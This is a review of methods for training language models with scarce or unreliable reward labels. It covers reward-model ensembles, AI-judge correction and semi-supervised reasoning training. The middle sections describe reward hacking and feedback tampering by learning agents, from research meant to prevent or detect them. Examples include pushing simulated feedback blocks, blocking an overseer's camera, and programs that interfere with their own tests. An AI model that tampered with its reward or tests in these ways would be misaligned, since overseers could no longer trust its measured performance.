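In the last row, the weighted rule gives X a lower score than any reward model did. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the models' scores could justify a value that low.

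Hahami and colleagues also propose setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF, so that developers don't have to choose λ separately. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, which would make λ 50, but they set λ to 0.1 in their tests of how disagreement grows. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β and the KL weight serve different purposes and need not match, and that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly estimated uncertainty.

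Small ensembles estimate the variance of their members' scores badly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 members. Comparison labels add to the problem because they usually don't record how strong a preference was.

Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, without an adversary, in which uncertainty *raises* the effective reward, so the mathematics does not show that caution is the right response to uncertainty. Choosing the cautious version means assuming that the policy will exploit the reward model's errors. Support for that assumption comes from the experiments on overoptimisation rather than from the formula.

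### Two origins in the 2016 paper

These methods respond to two passages in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The section on semi-supervised reinforcement learning suggests that an agent should give predicted rewards less weight than observed ones, or attach uncertainty estimates to the predictions. Pan and colleagues' method is closest to this idea because it also reduces an uncertain reward's effect on the policy. But the 2016 agent had observed rewards too, which kept their full weight, while a policy in RLHF normally trains only on predicted rewards.

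The idea of combining several rewards comes from the paper's section on reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a combination may be harder to exploit than any single reward, and they list the average (the mean rule), the minimum (the worst-case rule) and quantiles as possible ways to combine them. They also warn that some bad behaviour might affect all the rewards "in a correlated manner", which Eisenstein and colleagues observed seven years later.

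But the 2016 passage suggests combining different proxies for the same goal, or different physical implementations of one reward, which would vary more than five copies of one reward model. For the cleaning robot, these might be a camera that looks for dirt, a scale that weighs the rubbish and a question to the owner. Sweeping dirt under the rug would hide it from the camera but add no weight to the scale. Five reward models trained on the same photographs would probably all miss the hidden dirt.

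A third passage, on side effects, proposes an agent that is uncertain about its reward function and assumes from the start that random changes to its surroundings are more likely to be bad than good. That assumption could restrain the agent even when all its reward models agree, which a penalty on disagreement can't do.

Ensembles and penalties therefore belong mainly to the 2016 work on reward hacking, and they have only some features in common with the semi-supervised proposal. The policy learns from answers that nobody has judged, and researchers measure success by a separate stand-in for the true reward. Estimating where a reward model is unreliable also resembles learning when a proxy fails. But the 2016 agent would learn this by comparing the proxy with careful judgements, while an ensemble compares several proxies with one another. If no inspection had covered the rug trick, all the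 reward models could score it highly.

These methods do not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Coste and colleagues trained all five members of an ensemble on the same 46,000 comparisons that one reward model would have used. Their ensembles also helped with smaller datasets, so a developer might reach a given standard with fewer comparisons, but the researchers did not measure how many fewer. Pan and colleagues reserve a fifth of their labelled training data for setting the ranges, which leaves fewer labels for training the reward model.

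## Cheap signals checked by a few trusted labels

Amodei and colleagues wanted an agent to learn, from a few careful inspections, when to trust an easily observed signal such as visible dirt. Several newer methods combine cheap labels with trusted ones, usually by having a language model judge every item and people check some of them. Fewer papers study agents that can falsify the signal.

### Few good labels or many poor ones

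The term *weak supervision* covers two different problems. In the 2016 proposal, labels are reliable, but most episodes have none. In the other case, every example has a label, but many of the labels are wrong.

Suppose the owner wants to know what share of evenings went well. Carefully inspecting 100 random evenings would give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A camera that scores 10,000 evenings would reduce that to about half a point. But if the dirt is under the rug one evening in ten, and the camera scores those evenings as good, its estimate will be 10 points too high no matter how many evenings it scores.

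Correcting a systematic error like this takes either some reliable labels or knowledge that the learner already has.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied plentiful but poor labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had in mind future AI systems whose work people could judge only poorly, and they used a small language model as a stand-in for those people:

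1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. It would have recovered none of it if it had only learned to copy the small model's answers.

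Students can beat their teachers because they have already learned much of what the task requires in pretraining, so the labels mainly show which task it is. Students usually did beat their teachers on standard language tasks. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where the labels were human-style preferences between chatbot answers. Simple training there recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, recovering 10% would mean an accuracy of 63%.

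The correct labels in step 3 are used only to measure the result. In *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models*, Sam and Vavekanand (2024) connect this work with *sandwiching*, a design in which laypeople supervise a model and experts reveal only afterwards whether the laypeople judged it correctly. The 2016 agent has an advantage because it receives some expert verdicts while it is still learning.

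*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) removed the weak teacher. The method searches for a set of logically consistent labels, each of which the language model can predict from the others, then trains the model on them. On tasks such as checking answers to school mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels. It failed when the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model distinguished that preference from countless others. The same problem would arise with an owner who wants papers left exactly where they are, and a few labels from her would solve it.

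### Sending the doubtful labels to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combine the two kinds of label. A language model labels every pair of answers, and people relabel the pairs it probably got wrong. The method finds those pairs with a reward model:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair, following a short description of the task.
2. A reward model learns from these choices.
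3. For each pair, the method subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one, and sorts the pairs by this gap.
4. People relabel pairs near the bottom of the list.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, and the process repeats from step 3.

A reward model learns the patterns that fit most of its training labels, so its scores can contradict some of them. If GPT-4o usually picks accurate summaries but once picked an inaccurate one, that pair may end up with a gap of −1. RLTHF automatically reverses the label when the gap is strongly negative. The cut-off is the negative of the gap at the sorted curve's upper bend. If the bend is at +3, RLTHF reverses pairs below −3, and people start labeling at −3.

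The method also includes each human label four times in the training data, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it. It leaves out many doubtful AI labels in early rounds and lets more of them back in later. In a test on dialogue data, five rounds with both measures raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% with the same number of human labels but neither measure, and 75.7% with no human labels.

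The main tests used two public datasets of human comparisons, one of chatbot dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. With human labels for 6% of the dialogue data (roughly 9,700 pairs), accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With labels for 7% of the summary data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to label all the data and trained chatbots on the results. The table shows the share of comparisons in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred each chatbot to the model it started from.

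| Training labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and the same number of random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human annotation while using only a small part of the same annotations. Xu and colleagues credit its cleaner data, but the way they prepared the "human" labels may also explain the result. Before the experiments, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They had some grounds for this, since chatbots trained on the altered labels did better. But the reference labels then came partly from a reward model, and another reward model can probably learn such labels more easily than raw human judgements. Preparing them also required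 all the human labels. The 6–7% is therefore a share of cleaned-up labels in a simulation, and fresh annotators might have to supply more.

Like self-training, the method can miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o nearly always picks the longer answer, RLTHF will put most trust in the pairs where a long, poor answer won. In the rare pairs where GPT-4o rightly chose the shorter answer, the gap may be so negative that the method reverses a correct label. People do check some pairs at the trusted end, but fewer than one in a thousand. Those checks are enough to reveal that GPT-4o got the task wrong, but probably too few to reveal a bias that corrupts one label in twenty.

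### Correcting a biased judge

Another approach leaves the AI labels unchanged and uses the human labels to estimate how biased the AI labels are. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical technique, *prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 evenings. The owner inspects a random 200 of them and approves 65%, while the judge approves 80% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate appears to be 15 points too high, and subtracting those points from its 80% on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 65%. The owner's inspections alone give the same estimate, with a standard error of 3.4 points. If the judge's only mistakes are approving bad evenings, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the judge wrongly approved only 5% of evenings, the standard error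 would be about 1.6 points.

Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the training loss of DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons:

corrected loss = AI-label loss on all pairs − AI-label loss on checked pairs + human-label loss on checked pairs

They prove a limit on how far the true reward of the resulting policy can fall short of the best policy's. Up to a constant, the limit is

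(√(v/N) + √(v × ν/n) + √ν × w) / (β × ε)

N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, and ν is the rate at which the two disagree. v measures how flexible the policy is. w is the error from adjusting for any difference between the sources of the two sets of answers, and is zero if the sources are the same. β is the weight of the KL penalty, and ε is a lower bound on certain probabilities, which keeps the adjustment from depending on a few very rare answers.

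With enough AI labels the first term disappears, but the second shrinks only with more human labels or a better judge. A judge with a 4% disagreement rate makes the second term as small as 25 times as many human labels would with a worst-case judge. At 40%, the factor is only 2.5. The proof also assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes human choices and that the policy is flexible enough to represent the best policy.

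In the main experiments, a program reversed 40% of the labels at random and then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. On dialogue, a model trained on this mixture with ordinary DPO won 55.3% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers. The corrected version won 67.1%, which closed 92% of the gap to the 68.0% achieved by a model trained entirely on true labels. Random reversals are hardly a bias, however, and a more realistic test used a small language model as the cheap judge and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs, and the correction closed about 60% of the gap. For image generators, the related method *DeDPO* reportedly matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

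Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that full correction limits how much AI labels can help. However many AI labels a fully corrected method uses, its error stays above a minimum set by the human labels. If the training signals from human and AI labels have a correlation of 0.8 across examples, the AI labels can at best make each human label as useful as 2.8 human labels used alone.

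Their method therefore accepts some bias. It applies a fraction a of the correction, and the best value, with unlimited AI labels, is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the judge's bias, n is the number of human labels and S is the part of their variation that the AI labels can't predict. Take S = 1. With 50 human labels and a bias of 0.1, a is 0.33, so the method leaves two thirds of the bias in place. It does so because 50 labels would estimate the correction so badly that applying all of it would add more error than it removed. With 500 labels a rises to 0.83, and with 50 labels and a bias of 0.5 it is 0.93.

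Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models with human labels for 5% of the data and various existing models as judges. With a judge that agreed with people 74% of the time, their method reached 78% accuracy, compared with 71% for a fully corrected method and 66% for the human labels alone. Puzzlingly, their method still scored 71% with a judge that had random weights and agreed with people only half the time, even though such a judge provides no useful information. Some of the advantage must therefore come from another effect of the training procedure, which makes the other gains harder to attribute to the judge.

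Their last experiment is closer to the 2016 setting, because the policy learns from its own attempts. The policy was a three-billion-parameter language model solving school mathematics problems. A reward model scored every answer, and a program also checked the answers to 5% to 30% of the problems. At each step, the method compared the two scores on the checked problems and adjusted how heavily it relied on the reward model. Accuracy on new problems was 72.1% when 5% of the training problems were checked and 75.2% when 30% were, 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the fully corrected method.

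Comparing the two scores again matters when a policy is changing, because a reward model that judged the policy's earlier answers correctly may misjudge later ones. But the method applies the same degree of trust to every answer in a step, so it can't learn which conditions make the reward model unreliable, as the cleaning robot would have to do with the rug.

### Agents that can change the signal

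In the setups described so far, the judge may be wrong, but the learner can't alter what it reports. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind built *REALab*, a set of simulated 3D environments, to study agents that can alter their feedback. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel outside the simulated world. In REALab, the positions of simulated blocks encode the feedback. The agent can change it by bumping into the blocks or pushing them, much as it could alter the score display in the 2016 game. The researchers use a separate record of the true reward to check whether a high reading reflects good work.

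*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a two-part remedy. In the first part, the supervisor gives *approval*, a judgement of how good an action is, given its likely consequences. The agent tries to maximise only its present approval, so it gains nothing from tampering now to raise later scores. It could still gain from actions that corrupt the feedback immediately. The second part, *decoupling*, addresses these by asking the supervisor about an action sampled from the current policy independently of the one the agent takes.

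Suppose the robot chooses between cleaning, which deserves an approval of 1, and hacking the owner's scoring app, which deserves 0. Hacking adds 10 to whatever score the owner enters. In ordinary training, cleaning earns 1 and hacking earns 10, so the robot learns to hack.

With decoupling, a robot that cleans half the time and hacks the app half the time will have hacked the app in half the cases where it asks about cleaning. The average score is then (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 for cleaning and (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 for hacking. The corruption raises both averages by 5, so cleaning still scores 1 higher.

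The remedy still works if hacking fixes the display at 10, although the lead shrinks to 0.5. It can fail if the hack affects answers to the two questions differently. If a hacked app returns 10 for questions about hacking and 0 for questions about cleaning, hacking averages 5 and cleaning averages 0.5, so the robot learns to hack. Uesato and colleagues prove their guarantee for a class of corruptions that excludes this case. In REALab, agents trained in the usual way learned to push the blocks, while agents trained with decoupled approval did the task.

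The supervisor must be able to judge an action that nobody carried out. It is easy to say in advance whether throwing a given phone away would be good, but harder to say whether an evening's cleaning that never happened would have been thorough. The experiments also supplied feedback throughout training, so they did not test what happens when labels are scarce.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) returns to the first part of the remedy. Its agent optimises each step on its own, using an overseer's approval in place of the step's later effects. In one test, on a small grid, an agent can earn extra reward by first blocking a camera's view. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this plan, but the MONA agent did not, because the overseer saw no benefit in blocking the camera. The same restriction stops the agent from finding good plans that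 the overseer doesn't foresee.

In RLHF, a language model writes the answers that people compare, which gives it some influence over the labels. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) investigates how training can be exploited to strengthen such a model's biases. Language models acting as judges preferred its biased answers. To check whether people shared this preference, the researchers also surveyed 20 people, who chose the best and worst of four answers for a total of 1,000 prompts.

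### Sensors that fail together

A designer who doesn't trust one sensor can add others, but an AI system might fool all of them at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying this problem. Each example includes several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. In one dataset, the outcome is correct code and the measurements are test results. Some programs pass every test only because they interfere with the testing.

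The designers know that part of the data is free of tampering, so they can trust the measurements there. In the rest, a detector has to distinguish real successes from faked ones among examples where every measurement is positive. It can use the internal activity of a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection.

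The task is hard because the trusted cases contain no examples of tampering. If the owner inspects only evenings when nobody touched the rug, the rules "the room is clean" and "all the sensors report a clean room" fit her verdicts equally well. The two rules differ only on evenings when something made the sensors report a dirty room as clean.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) starts from this ambiguity. The method trains several predictors that agree on the labelled examples but disagree on some unlabelled ones. On the tampering benchmark it did about as well as earlier methods, even though it didn't use the untrusted measurements. It produces a short list of possible rules, and someone still has to choose one. Inspecting a single evening on which the predictors disagree could be enough to decide. This suggests a better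 use of disagreement than an ensemble of near-identical reward models allows.

### Scarce labels, learned trust and tampering together

| Feature of the 2016 proposal | Weak-to-strong | RLTHF | Frankel and colleagues, mathematics | Decoupled approval in REALab | Tampering benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable reward, rarely seen | The student never sees it | Yes, for 6–7% of pairs | Yes, for 5–30% of problems | No, feedback throughout | Yes, where no tampering occurs |
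| Learns from other experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little is left unlabelled | Yes |
| Chooses its labels | No | Yes | No | No, it draws queries at random | No |
| Learns which proxies to trust | No | It finds labels that break a pattern | One level of trust per step | No | Yes, this is the task |
| Can tamper with a proxy | No | No | It can exploit the reward model's errors | Yes | The data contain tampering, but no agent learns to do it |
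| Success counts true reward and costs | True accuracy only | Labels, but not computing | Labels, but not computing | True reward only | Detection only |

None of these experiments combines scarce labels, learned trust and a falsifiable signal with an agent that is still learning. The tampering benchmarks have the first three in some form, but their examples are fixed, so detectors are never tested against a policy that adapts to them. REALab has an adapting policy, but its feedback is plentiful.

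The mathematics experiment would have to be changed so that its model could alter the reward model's score and the method learned which answers make that score unreliable. The method would also have to request its own labels, because random checks on 5% of problems would catch a trick used on one problem in 1,000 only once in every 20,000 problems on average.

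## Reasoning models trained with few known answers

In Frankel and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a program could check an answer only if someone had already worked out the right one. The same limit applies to much of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), now a standard way to train language models to reason. The model writes several attempts at a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Training usually uses GRPO, the algorithm that Pan and colleagues modified. Checking takes almost no effort, but known answers can be expensive in fields such as medicine and finance, where experts have to supply them.

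In December 2025, the name "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" reappeared for training on questions of which only some have known answers. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was the first of several such methods, which use agreement among the model's own answers to fill in the missing ones.

### Voting, and why it collapses

When a question has no known answer, a program can use the model's majority answer as a pseudo-label, treating it as correct. If five of eight attempts end in 12 and three end in 15, the five get a reward of 1 and the three get 0. TTRL, a method from 2025, trains only on these pseudo-labels. Related methods reward attempts that the model writes with high confidence.

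These signals can improve a model substantially. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 questions without the answers. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.0% to 38.2% with voting and 38.3% with the best confidence method. Training with all the answers gave 45.5%. Some of the gain probably came from drawing out abilities the model already had, since Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 37.6%.

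However, voting strengthens whichever answer is already most common. If the right answer is 15 but the model answers 12 on 60% of its attempts and 15 on the rest, 12 wins a vote among eight attempts 59% of the time and ties another 23%. Training then makes 12 more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote. A model that gave the same answer to every question would match every majority vote while getting nearly every question wrong.

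Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes. Performance improved at first, then fell sharply after the accuracy of the pseudo-labels had begun to decline. When the researchers trained only on the correct pseudo-labels, performance stayed stable. This identifies the cause but isn't a remedy, because the researchers needed the true answers to find the wrong pseudo-labels.

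The speed of the collapse varies. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed within tens of training steps without labels.

### Matching learning histories

One remedy is to mix in some known answers. An attempt then earns 1 for matching the true answer on a labelled question, or the majority answer on an unlabelled one. Yang and colleagues found that this mixed reward helps little by itself. A model trained on 1,000 labelled questions scored 39.4%. With 3,000 unlabelled questions added, it scored 39.2% using voting and 40.0% using the best confidence method.

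Their method, TraPO, uses the mixed reward but filters the unlabelled questions. It records each question's *pass rate* in every epoch (one pass through the training questions). For a labelled question, this is the share of attempts that are correct. For an unlabelled question, it is the share that match the majority answer. TraPO then compares each unlabelled question's history, u, with the average history of the trusted questions, r:

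similarity = Σ(u × r) / √(Σu² × Σr²)

The sums run over the epochs. Training starts with only the labelled questions while the histories build up. TraPO then admits the most similar unlabelled questions, along with any whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, and adds their histories to the trusted set.

Suppose the trusted average over four epochs is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8:

| Unlabelled question | Pass rates | Similarity |
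|---|---|---|
| A, majority answer right | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.99 |
| B, majority answer keeps changing | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C, majority answer wrong | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.99 |

The filter excludes B but admits C. On an unlabelled question, growing agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as learning the right one, and it also precedes a collapse. TraPO therefore depends on such cases being uncommon among the questions it selects. Yang and colleagues give some evidence that they are. Performance was more than 40% higher on the tenth of questions with the most similar histories than on the tenth with the least similar.

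The main results, averaged over the six mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Training questions | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled | Best unsupervised method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | Known answers only | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | Known answers only | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 45.6% |
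| 45,000 labelled | Known answers only | 45.5% |

Yang and colleagues' detailed results don't support the claim in their abstract that TraPO with 4,000 labels beat training with 45,000 on all benchmarks. TraPO scored lower on two of the mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC, and tied on a third, Minerva. Its average lead of 0.1 points is negligible. It led more clearly on three tests outside mathematics, 59.7% to 57.3%.

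Using about a tenth of the labels is also a less dramatic saving than it sounds, because the first 4,000 labels alone gave 43.1% and the other 41,000 added only 2.4 points. TraPO made up that difference with 12,000 unlabelled questions.

TraPO also helped when the unlabelled questions came from another field. With 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions on other subjects, it scored 41.0% on mathematics and 56.9% on the other tests. Labelling all 2,000 questions gave 41.9% and 57.8%.

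### Which answers are worth buying

TraPO works with whatever labels it receives, while Wang and colleagues let the learner choose which questions to have labeled. In each round, the model attempts a batch of questions, the learner requests the true answers to some of them, and votes can supply the rest. The learner can request answers to at most 20% of the questions over the whole of training.

To measure how much a true answer would change training, they define the *corrective advantage gap*. It uses GRPO's advantages, the rewards standardised within each group of attempts. The gap is

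√( Σ (advantage under the true answer − advantage under the pseudo-label)² )

where the sum runs over the attempts. In the example with eight attempts, suppose the right answer is 15:

| Final answer | Attempts | Advantage under the pseudo-label, 12 | Advantage under the true answer, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 | 3 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

The pseudo-label reverses every advantage. The squares of the eight advantages add up to 8 in each column, so the gap is 2√8, or about 5.7, the largest possible value for eight attempts. Training on the pseudo-label would push the model in exactly the opposite direction from training on the true answer.

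If only one of the three minority attempts is correct, the gap is about 4.9. If none is correct, the gap is about 2.8. The true answer then gives every attempt a reward of 0, so every advantage becomes zero and the label only cancels a harmful update. Dropping the question would do the same without a label. If all eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, the gap is zero because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts. The gap therefore measures how much a label would change the next update, not how wrong the model is.

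When Wang and colleagues used true answers to calculate the gaps and spent the label budget on the largest ones, performance improved more than with random choice or with rules based on the spread of answers. But a learner can't calculate the gap before it has the label. Their practical method, CARE, estimates it with two small neural networks, which look at the model's internal activity, the lengths of the attempts and how the answers divide:

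1. The first network estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the questions with the highest probabilities and trains on their pseudo-labels, multiplying each advantage by that probability.
2. For the remaining questions, the second network estimates how many of the minority attempts are correct, which gives an expected gap.
3. CARE requests true answers for the questions with the largest expected gaps and drops the rest.
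4. The new labels train both networks for the next round.

If the second network assigns a probability of one half to all three minority attempts being correct and one half to none being correct, the expected gap is (5.7 + 2.8) / 2, or about 4.2. In a test with the four-billion-parameter model, training worked best when the pseudo-labelled questions that were kept made up a quarter of each batch. With another fifth labelled, 55% of the batch goes unused.

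Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, for Qwen3 models of three sizes, were:

| True answers used | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| 20%, chosen by the real gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |

Randomly chosen labels added 0.1 points for the 4B model and left the other two models slightly worse than they were with no labels. The reason seems to be that the remaining 80% of questions kept their majority-vote answers, including the wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues dropped those questions and trained the rival methods only on the labelled 20%, all of the methods improved.

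That is the 2016 baseline of throwing away the unlabelled episodes, and it is hard to beat. CARE beat most of these label-only versions, but not all. It got some benefit from unlabelled questions, since removing its pseudo-labels lowered performance on all three models. But part of its lead over the other methods in the table comes from discarding questions. This would explain how it beat selection by the real gap, which had better information but kept all the other pseudo-labels.

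Wang and colleagues' formal goal is to maximize the performance of the best version of the model at any point in training, so a method can do well by this measure even if its performance later collapses. Finding the best version also requires known answers beyond the 20% budget.

### Choosing before training begins

CARE needs labels on demand throughout training. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) instead presents PivotTrace, which chooses the questions to label beforehand. It finds points where a model switches from one line of reasoning to another. Later parts of the text tend to refer back to these points, producing peaks in the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. PivotTrace counts the peaks in one attempt per question and treats a high count as a sign that the model will probably fail.

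The method needs true answers to 100 questions spread across the ranking to estimate where the model's accuracy drops below 70% and below 30%. It removes questions above 70% from the training set, labels those in the middle by majority vote, and labels those below 30% with true answers.

With the Qwen3-4B base model, this meant labelling 29.3% of the questions and discarding 42.1%. The resulting model scored 49.5% on mathematics, compared with 49.2% for a model trained on the whole dataset with every answer. Without discarding any questions, PivotTrace scored 48.9% and random labelling scored 46.3%. Random labelling with twice as many labels scored only 47.7%. More than two thirds of the randomly labelled questions already had a correct majority answer, so their labels added little.

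PivotTrace mostly requested answers to questions on which fewer than 20% of attempts were correct. Rival methods chose questions with accuracies between 30% and 60%, where the attempts were more evenly divided. Divided attempts differ from near-ties in human preferences, where a label may show only that people disagree. A mathematics question has a right answer however divided the attempts are, and the label is most useful when the majority answer is wrong. But a question that the model gets wrong without changing course would have few peaks, so PivotTrace could discard it as already mastered.

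### Signs of correctness inside the model

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on TraPO, returned to random labels in *GeoMin* and looked for a better filter than TraPO's. When they retested TraPO with labels for 10% of the questions, it scored 43.8%, against 43.2% for simply mixing labels and votes. About 82% of the pseudo-labels TraPO selected were right, but it selected only 12.3% of the reliable ones. A single question's pass rate often goes up and down even when the model is learning it, while the average history that TraPO uses for comparison rises smoothly.

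GeoMin uses the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each attempt and keeps only its direction. During training on labelled questions, the states of correct attempts begin to point in one general direction and those of incorrect attempts in another. GeoMin fits a probability distribution to the directions in each group, using the layers that separate the two groups best.

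For an unlabelled question, it calculates how much more closely each attempt matches the correct group than the incorrect one. It adds this figure for attempts that gave the majority answer, subtracts it for the others, and divides the total by the number of attempts. If five majority attempts score +0.4 each and three minority attempts score −0.6 each, the result is (5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6) / 8, or about 0.48, which supports the majority answer. If the signs are reversed, the result is about −0.48, and the majority is probably wrong. This check can reject a wrong answer that the model gives more and more consistently, as with question C.

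Training has two stages. The first uses only labelled questions and gives extra weight to those where the two groups overlap. The second adds unlabelled questions that pass the filter. With Qwen3-8B and labels for 10% of the questions, GeoMin scored 47.9%, compared with 46.7% for full labelling. Its filter selected 88.5% of the reliable pseudo-labels, and 89.5% of all the pseudo-labels it selected were right.

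Removing the second stage lowered the score by 1.7 points, to about 46.2%. That version uses no unlabelled questions, yet it beat TraPO by more than two points and came within half a point of full labelling. More than half of GeoMin's lead over TraPO therefore comes from using the labelled tenth better. Zhu and colleagues note that they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and that the first stage takes longer in models whose hidden states separate the two groups poorly at the start.

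### Replacing the vote with a judge

Another way to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes is to have a different model score its attempts. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use known answers to score attempts at labelled questions and a larger language model to judge attempts at unlabelled ones. The larger model is prompted to judge whether the reasoning is correct, and the score depends only on the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the simplest version of the formula gives a reward of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Scores below a threshold become zero.

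In these experiments, the known answers made training with the judge's rewards more stable, and the judge helped the smaller model on related tasks. Shen and colleagues report gains over known answers alone of 5 to 10 points for models with under a billion parameters, and about 1.5 points for a model with 6.7 billion. This approach needs a judge that is good at the task, and the new risk is that the judge's errors will affect training.

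Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, trained their own judge on 200 labelled questions and used it to select 2,911 attempts from 100,000 unlabelled mathematics problems. They then trained a small model to imitate those attempts. This is supervised rather than reinforcement learning, but it addresses the same shortage of labels. The model's accuracy was 30.1%, compared with 26.6% when trained on the 200 labelled questions alone and 30.6% when trained on 3,000. The test had only 500 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. The researchers also used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training, so the method needed at least 700 labels in total.

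The newest methods take more account of how uncertain a guessed reward is. *Range-GRPO* (2026) turns a judge's score into a range of plausible rewards, using a few labels and the conformal method that Pan and colleagues applied to reward models. *SpeCal* (2026) uses no labels. It leaves the majority-vote rewards unchanged and adjusts the resulting advantages to reflect how reliable they are.

A third recent project, *DE-Venus* by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), combines TraPO, GeoMin and several other methods in one software framework. It includes a second version of TraPO, which treats an unlabelled question as reliable once its majority answer has a high pass rate, a rising trend and a stable history. Question C could pass that test if its wrong answer stayed the same. The researchers, some of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, also tried the framework on business tasks. They report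 an improvement of up to 14 points on a measure of credit assignment with a fixed budget of 500 labels.

### Known answers and careful inspections

GeoMin and CARE come closest, of the methods covered so far, to the two basic settings that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. GeoMin uses labels for a random 10% of questions, much like the simplest 2016 experiment, in which an agent sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes. CARE matches the setting in which the agent requests labels while it is learning. Researchers test both methods by measuring accuracy on new questions against the true answers.

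CARE and GeoMin also learn when to trust a proxy, in their case the majority vote. Their evidence comes from the labelled questions, and they keep updating it as the policy changes, which the detectors in the tampering benchmarks didn't have to do.

The policy can also corrupt this proxy, because its own answers decide the vote. Under majority voting, training that rewarded the corrupted signal led to collapse. Christiano wanted such signals to serve only as evidence. These methods instead use the vote as the reward on unlabelled questions once it has passed a filter, so any wrong answer that gets through the filter is still rewarded for agreement.

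The true reward also differs from the one in the 2016 proposal, which was a careful human judgement of one episode. An owner who inspects the office on Tuesday learns nothing about Wednesday. A known answer can grade eight attempts today and eight more next week with almost no extra work, so each label provides many more rewards. A known answer is also easier to trust than a three-hour inspection, although it checks only the final answer and not the reasoning.

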